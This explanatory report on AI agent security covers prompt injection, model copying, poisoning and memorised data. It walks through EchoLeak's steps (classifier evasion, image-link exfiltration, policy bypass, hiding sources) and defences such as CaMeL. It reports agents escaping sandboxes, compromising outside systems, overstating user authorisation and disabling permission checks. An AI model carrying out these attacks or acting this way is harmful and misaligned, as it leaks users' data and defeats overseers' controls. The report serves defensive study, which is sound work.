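# Security Risks of AI Agents: Data Breaches, Model Theft, Poisoning and Memorised Training Data

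## What an AI agent is and how it can leak, be copied or be corrupted

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools such as email, a browser or a command line. While a chatbot writes text for a person to read, an agent also writes requests to run tools, which a program around the model carries out. Companies give agents access to mailboxes, source code and financial systems, and this creates four security problems. An agent can send private data to an outsider. A competitor can copy the model by querying it. An attacker can corrupt the material the model learns from or looks up. The model can also reproduce personal text it memorised in training.

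The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that the model in an agent chooses the steps, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools; and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and sites it can reach.

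### The loop of reading, deciding and acting

For example, an AI office assistant might read an employee's email, search the company's files and open web addresses. The employee could ask it to find a supplier's latest quote and check it against the budget.

The model reaches the mailbox only through the harness, which first assembles a text from the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request. This text is called the context, and it is everything the model receives at one moment. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates a reply one token at a time. The reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the context and sends the full context back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026)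 describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant would work in much the same way. When the assistant searches the mailbox and then the files, the harness adds the supplier's email and then the budget to the context. The assistant then opens a link in the email to a price list, and the harness adds that web page too. The loop stops when the model produces a message and no further tool request.

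In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from the supplier's email is still there many steps later, alongside whatever the assistant has fetched since. The context has a maximum length, and when a conversation approaches it, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version. Items in the context also have role labels, which indicate how much weight the model should give them. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

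When a session ends, the context is lost except for whatever the harness saves. Agents with memory keep notes between sessions. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, these memories are files that several agents can share, and a log records which agent and session each one came from. When an agent reads a note in a later session, the note enters the context as more text.

Many of the tools agents use come from third parties. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created, lets developers connect outside services to an agent. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public servers for it above 10,000. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, and Bolin notes that those tools must enforce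 their own guardrails.

### From text to weights, and from weights to an API

The model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, describes training as two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, much of it text from across the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This teaches a language model to predict the next token. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into a usable assistant by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding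 outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct proof or working code. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send a context and receive an answer. For a context of tokens t₁ … tₙ, the model computes a probability p(t | t₁ … tₙ) for every token t in its vocabulary, and OpenAI lets customers request the logarithms of such probabilities along with the reply. Its API can also return the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text the model writes before its answer, as a summary plus an encrypted block. The customer's program sends the block back with the next request, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it.

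### Four risks and what each attacker needs

An attacker can steal the company's private data by getting the assistant to read a single document, such as an email. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in that document, and the model follows them as though the employee had typed them. The assistant searches the files for what the attacker wants, then opens a web address on the attacker's server with the findings written into the address. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the company's network, and can steal anything the assistant can reach.

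Some practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum relays a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. The office assistant has all three, and its owner probably couldn't remove any of them entirely and still have the product. Partial limits are more practical, such as reading mail only from trusted senders or sending it only to approved recipients.

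*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia, three US universities and elsewhere, describes a real case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping, a small program that checks whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping as part of an address, and the routine lookup of that address sent the keys to the attacker. The paper examines eleven attacks on agents, and in every one information crossed a boundary that a sound policy would have stopped it from crossing.

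Companies as well as criminals send text aimed at other people's agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts requesting local data and their operating instructions as an anti-abuse measure, and that it said in December 2026 it would stop.

An attacker can copy the model through a paid account by sending a great many queries and keeping the answers. The answers can be used to train another model, a technique called distillation, and the numerical outputs of an API can reveal something about the weights directly. Queries are cheap, with Zhang and colleagues giving OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 as $2.50 per million input tokens. The copying harms the firm that trained the model, and the employee's company may never notice it. The firm loses part of the advantage its training budget bought. It also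 loses oversight, since its usage logs and terms of service do not cover a copy on someone else's machine.

An attacker who wants to corrupt the model can put up a web page and wait for a developer to scrape it. Developers filter their training data, but there is too much of it for any team to read line by line. Poisoned pages can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input, and every customer of the model then inherits it. Corrupting an agent's memory is quicker, because the attacker only has to get a false note saved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hostile document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, so the same attack both poisoned the memory and leaked data. Victims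 of either kind of poisoning can no longer rely on the agent, possibly long after the hostile text has gone.

An attacker can extract memorised text through a chat window alone. Training adjusts a model's weights rather than storing documents, but the weights can still hold some passages closely enough for the model to write them out again if the attacker finds the right questions. The people whose information is exposed may never have used an AI product. If the company had also trained the assistant's model on old staff emails, locking the mailbox would not stop the model from revealing any emails held in its weights.

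### Where the assumptions of conventional security fail

Security engineers rely on keeping code separate from data. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so that a program cannot run whatever a stranger has just sent it. Databases can use parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. This prevents SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them.

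Language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the scoring instruction and the CV as one stream. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour text labelled as instructions, or by marking outside text as data. Neither method creates an enforced boundary, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

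A perfect boundary would also make agents less useful, because they are useful partly for their ability to pick up new instructions as they work, for instance by reading a web page that explains how to use a service. The boundary would not stop lies either. If the supplier's email gives a false bank account number, the assistant can pass it on without obeying any hidden command.

Access rights also fail to stop the attack. Conventional systems assign these rights to accounts and check each request against them. The office assistant uses the employee's account, so every search it runs for the attacker is one the employee was entitled to make. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges manipulates into acting for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with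 cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, points out that the resulting audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

The standard answer is to give the agent fewer rights, which helps, but it is hard to know in advance which rights an agent needs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent's needs depend on what the user asks for that day, in ordinary language. David C quotes a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. If this rule were applied strictly, the assistant would lose access to the company's files when it opened the supplier's email, so it could not compare the supplier's quote with the budget, which was its whole task. Another approach is to track where information goes instead of who may open it. But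 the model blends everything in its context, so the cautious course is to give each output the restrictions of every input, and soon everything carries every restriction.

Engineers can usually fix a software flaw by changing the code, but an AI agent's weaknesses are harder to patch. Anthropic could close the ping route by requiring approval for ping, but the model would remain as open to persuasion as before. A filter for known attack phrases fails because there are endless ways to rephrase one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Backdoors and memorised text are spread across a great many weights, so there is no faulty line for an engineer to correct. Cryptographers can prove a system secure by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic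 Computing* (2025) finds it unclear what the equivalent assumption for agents could be.

Researchers disagree about how much the software around the model can make up for this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted and having a separate, predictable program check every action against a written policy. One objection is that capable agents will find holes in whatever confines them, as OpenAI's agents did during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off. Without direction from any outside attacker, they used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around network restrictions, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper replies that the confinement was incomplete, since the package service could make requests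 on the agents' behalf. That seems right, but it means the defence works only if engineers have found every indirect path. The Frontier Model Forum would combine fixed controls with trained detectors, because fixed controls alone may reduce agents' usefulness too much. Anthropic uses several layers of defence and says that even together they are no guarantee.

### What remains ordinary security

Much of agent security is ordinary computer security. The harness, the tool servers and the computers they run on have bugs that someone has to patch. Agents log in to other services with secret keys, which thieves can steal when organisations leave them unchanged for years or share them among several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's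 workflow inherits all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The directorate lists familiar remedies: minimum access for each role, credentials that expire when the job is done, and checks on third-party components.

An AI agent with too much access can do damage even in routine work. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a code review, collected the computer's stored variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

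Data can also leak from the provider, even if a company defends its office assistant perfectly against hostile email. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials that would reveal any later use. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties visited the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos reported evidence that providers had been compromised and that resellers of model access had read customers' prompts without authorisation.

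## An email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real product much like the imagined office assistant. Before answering an employee's question, it searches the company's material: the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak some of that material by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it before the two companies made it public in June 2025. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

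### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Although only a company's staff can ask Copilot questions, anyone can email text to them. For the attack to work, Copilot first had to retrieve the email. It retrieves passages that seem relevant to the question, so a short email on one subject would rarely be picked up. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes Aim's solution, a long email whose passages covered many everyday office subjects and repeated the same instructions under each. An employee's question on any of those subjects could then bring the attacker's instructions into the context alongside internal files, with no safeguard to keep the two apart.

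Microsoft had a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reached Copilot. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as requests to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ordinary office mail is full of requests, so instructions like these are hard for any classifier to detect. Ravia adds that good collections of real attacks to use as training data are scarce.

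Copilot's model now had the attacker's instructions and the company's information in one context. The instructions told it to find the most sensitive item in that context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attack could expose the chat history, the files Copilot had fetched and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files. The attack Ravia describes is a little narrower, since the model chose from what was already in the context, which depended largely on what the employee had asked.

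Copilot could not send email by itself, so the data had to leave through its answer. Microsoft also had a filter that removed links to outside websites before the employee saw them, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the markup language Copilot uses to format its answers. The attack still required the employee to click the link. Aim then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. The filter had the same gap for images. No picture has to exist at the address, because the attacker's server records every address a browser requests, including the stolen text inside it.

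The browser still blocked the image. Microsoft had given Copilot's page a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the page may load material. The list included many of Microsoft's own sites but not the attacker's. Aim first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker. Aim then found a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on a user's behalf without an invitation. The policy allowed the browser to contact this service, which then contacted the attacker's site.

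Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the attack. The email included an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image.

### The fix, and whether anyone lost data

Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in Spain's official vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and lists it as not exploited. According to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), CISA,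 the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded exploitation as "none" but judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

Ravia likewise reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Many had probably been exposed, because company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw, but there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their case study's subtitle and describe it as the first known case of an attacker's tool causing actual data loss in a live AI product, but their timeline records no attacks outside research. They worked from public documents and did not reproduce the attack.

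The attack's novelty is also debatable. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia replies, in effect, that the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or could leak only very limited data. Both descriptions seem fair, because the image trick was old but Aim added a way to deliver it to people who did nothing unusual. Aim also had a product to sell, and Ravia's article ends by recommending the company's guardrails.

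Reddy and Gujral judged which step of the attack each possible defence would stop. Marking outside text as untrusted should help against the hidden instructions, but they did not expect it to stop the automatic leak. A stricter list of permitted image sources should stop the leak, but the model would be just as likely to follow the email's instructions. They did not test these judgements experimentally. The judgements are consistent with the usual practice of vendors, who tend to block the specific route that researchers have found.

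### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025) published *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which gave practitioners the name they now use for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison had earlier coined "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Willison advises users who assemble their own agents from different tools to avoid the trifecta altogether. The advice applies even to users with software that blocks 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security.

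EchoLeak fits the description, and removing any one of the three elements would have stopped the attack. Without the outside email, Copilot would have had no hostile instructions to follow. Without the internal files and chats, there would have been little worth stealing, and without the image request, the stolen text would have stayed on the employee's screen.

It is hard to tell whether an agent has all three. Microsoft had tried to remove external communication from Copilot with a link filter and a content security policy, so an engineer checking the design against Willison's list could reasonably have concluded that Copilot had only two. Aim's researchers found the third after some tedious searching through Microsoft's services. Willison warns that the ways to get data out are almost limitless, and includes loading an image or offering a link among them. The list is therefore more useful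 for explaining a leak afterwards than for certifying that a product is safe.

It also covers only theft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a marketing email makes an agent mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. No data leaves the company, but the user misses the deadline. This kind of attack needs only untrusted text and an agent with permission to change something.

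In April 2026, researchers disclosed similar flaws in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, and in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Similar findings on browser assistants followed in July. Microsoft also published another advisory for Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which again required no action from customers. This flaw may not have involved prompt injection, since information leaks can have other causes.

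Disclosures like these show that a product could leak data. Proving that someone stole data takes separate evidence, which may be hard to find. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to read only an agent's final answer, and that the record of its tool calls is usually too long and complex for a person to check. A company whose agent had leaked a file this way might have no reason to investigate.

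### How often current agents fall for it

The largest public test ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the website of Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing of AI models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, with $171,800 in prizes. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly into the chat. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. A session could contain several attempts, so 27.1% is not the chance that a single hostile email works. Across the whole contest, about 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%.

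Gray Swan's follow-up contest tested indirect injection alone, and usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it, as Copilot's answer did in EchoLeak. Dziemian and colleagues report 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and 8,648 successes. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These lower rates are not evidence of a year's progress, because the contest used different scenarios, a stricter definition of success and a different way of counting.

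These figures are also an upper bound on what a single message could do. Participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas Aim's researchers did not know how Copilot's search engine worked. But a successful attack is easy to reuse. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, depending on the model. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the task as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

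Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

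Later models resist attacks of this kind much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests because they worked on many models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

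The same document reports a much less reassuring test using Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Anthropic also ran the test with its "probes" switched on. These check material from tools for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

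| Model (with reasoning on) | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Shade: share of attempts that succeeded | Shade: scenarios broken | Shade: scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the strongest of the three against the fixed attacks, yet Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. The contrast is sharper in coding, where the fixed attacks beat Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while Shade broke 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic says that Shade's conditions favour the attacker, because a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. That is a fair point about a company's private assistant, but a weaker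 one about a widely sold product, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

Fixed tests also become outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure in the September document is 4.8%. The reported test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, which probably explains most of the rise.

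A score of zero needs the same care. The Decoder also reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm working for Anthropic measured a 0.00% attack success rate for Anthropic's coding agent across 72 scenarios. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that attackers who adapt can also easily get past published defences for which no successful attacks had been reported.

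Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has a commercial interest in them. Gray Swan sells the kind of testing that its contests advertise. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the study that ranked their models, although participants did not know which model they were attacking. Anthropic chose which results to put in its own document, and the comparison with rivals is imperfect because the other models ran through their public interfaces, with whatever protections those included. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, a result that helps PromptArmor sell its security products.

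Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol is 97.13% robustness to indirect injection, or about one failure in 35. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.1% because the two companies used different attacks. The failure rate after many attempts, both with and without safeguards, would help a buyer. When VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures, only one developer had published either rate.

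### Leaks with no attacker

These rates don't cover agents that leak data by accident. The coding assistant that leaked passwords in Udinmwen's account had not read any hostile text, so neither a filter for injected instructions nor a design that keeps untrusted text away from an agent's decisions would have prevented the leak.

Anthropic has found related behaviour while monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few others, the model started additional agents with the permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in each the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its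 sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

An accidental leak differs from an attack mainly in where the data ends up. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email specified the attacker's own server as the destination. If an agent copies a password into a code review, the password goes to everyone who can read the review, which may be a few colleagues or anyone on the internet, and the harm depends on whether any of them misuses it. Companies can reduce both risks by limiting what the agent can read and checking what it sends out, while training a model to ignore hostile instructions addresses only the attacks.

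## An agent design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a design for AI agents in which the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere published it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Most defences, including the classifier that EchoLeak got past, try to recognise hostile instructions or train the model to resist them. CaMeL's designers assumed that some hostile instructions will always get through, so they built software around the model to limit what those instructions can do.

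The design splits the agent's work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails, web pages and files and returns values from them, such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter also runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and the tags on its inputs, then allows or denies the call.

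### One request through two agents

Suppose an employee tells the office's AI assistant, "send the report to the address in Bob's email". Bob's email gives an address, but it also quotes a stranger's message with a hidden instruction to send the company's client list to an outside account.

In an ordinary agent, the harness adds the whole email to the context, which then contains both the stranger's instruction and the employee's request. The model chooses its next step based on everything in the context. If it follows the hidden instruction, it searches the files for the client list and emails the list to the stranger. It can then also send the report, so the employee sees a finished task.

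In CaMeL, the planner writes the program before any model has read the email. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for the report", email)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter fetches Bob's email, tags it as outside text and passes it to the quarantined model. The hidden instruction may well fool that model, but the model cannot open files or send mail, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it. No line of the program fetches the client list. The planner receives neither the email nor the address, so the stranger cannot make it add such a line.

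Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email. The company might require that a confidential report go only to the readers listed in its tag. If Bob's address belongs to a listed reader, the interpreter sends the report; otherwise, it blocks the email.

A cleverer stranger would ignore the client list and write that Bob's address has changed. The quarantined model might then return the stranger's address, and the program would send the report there while still following its plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping an altered recipient address "by design", but this depends on a policy that someone has to write. The policy above would block the stranger's address, but it would also block a genuine new address from Bob, because both come from the same email and the interpreter cannot tell which is genuine.

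### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text cannot change which tool calls the program contains or the rules for when they run. The planner writes the program using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an instruction hidden in untrusted text cannot add a tool call, however it is worded. Untrusted text can still affect the values that the program passes to its tools, and which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows. Policies can restrict those values, but how well they do so depends on how well they are written.

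The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, and it does not cover the wording of the agent's answer. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a summary of a hostile document can repeat the document's instructions, and the employee who reads it might carry them out.

An attacker can do harm by influencing which branch of a program an agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The agents' programs included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code stopped only some of these advertisements, and a second model could not reliably tell the fake notices from real ones.

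Some requests give untrusted text control from the start. In one test task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that with policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, so whoever altered the file controlled the agent. In another task, the agent must pay a bill as a file directs, and an attacker can replace the file with a false bill. Garby and colleagues regard such forgeries as the limit of any defence that tracks where data came from. CaMeL's designers also treat this attack as out of scope.

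Garby and colleagues also found flaws in the tracking. The interpreter tags a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips such a step. The unchanged value can still reveal the secret by showing that the program skipped the step. The loop that reruns the planner after a failure can also leak information, because it runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of information, so enough attempts could reveal a whole secret.

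The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent pasted into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers propose passing instructions and data between agents separately, with the tags still attached.

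### Results on the AgentDojo benchmark

CaMeL's designers tested it on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had introduced the year before. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 74 tools and 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or inviting someone whose address is on their website. Each setting also has several attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting produces 629 security tests. Later versions have 949, because the workspace gained eight more goals. Ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the task and the attack each succeeded. The benchmark's designers avoided using a model as judge because an injected instruction might fool it too.

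The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the design completed 67% of tasks, a figure Tallam and Miller repeat. A revision in June 2025 raised it to 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The result depends heavily on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, CaMeL's published completion rate was 53.6%, and no attack succeeded. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) measured 83.0% for GPT-4o without a defence, though they could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results. CaMeL's designers report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

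CaMeL did less well in later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation and CaMeL's policies may each explain part of the gap. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and it completed 66.7% with policies off and 37.5% with them on. They also found that the separation alone would block the attack in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, because the attacker needed a tool call or file that the honest program would never use. The other 47 attacks could succeed within the honest program, so stopping them depends on the policies.

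A score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a defence works. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found bugs, flawed measures of success and weak attacks in AgentDojo. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for groups of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence. The argument about what CaMeL's planner can see is better evidence for CaMeL, because it does not depend on which attacks are tested.

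### Training and filtering

Developers can also train the model to ignore commands in the material it reads. The agent can then still change its plan as it learns more, and users have nothing to configure. But training only makes attacks less likely to succeed and doesn't rule them out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests but 3.77% of indirect ones. Florian Tramèr, who helped design CaMeL and AgentDojo, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have improved at telling instructions from data but remain "very, very far from being reliable".

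Filters act on outside text before the agent's main model reads it. A detector flags suspected injections, while a sanitiser uses another model to delete them and pass on the rest. Gentler methods only mark the outside text as data, or repeat the user's request after it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared several of these on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
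|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking outside text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL (published figures) | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

In these tests, the sanitiser stopped every attack and completed more tasks than CaMeL. But the sanitiser is a language model that reads hostile text, and these attacks were not written to fool it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their own perfect score as a sign that the benchmark was too easy, and proposed a stronger test in which another model keeps rewriting failed attacks.

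Attackers who adapt to a defence usually beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences using both automated search and human attackers, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An attacker can adapt to CaMeL too, but only by fooling the quarantined model, and this can at most produce a false value or send the program down the wrong branch. Training that makes the quarantined model harder to fool would therefore still be useful.

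### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a much simpler rule without building an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company should have another reliable way to check them. Meta adapted the rule partly from Willison's lethal trifecta, but widened the last property to include changing things. The rule therefore also covers the marketing email that made an agent hide a contract deadline.

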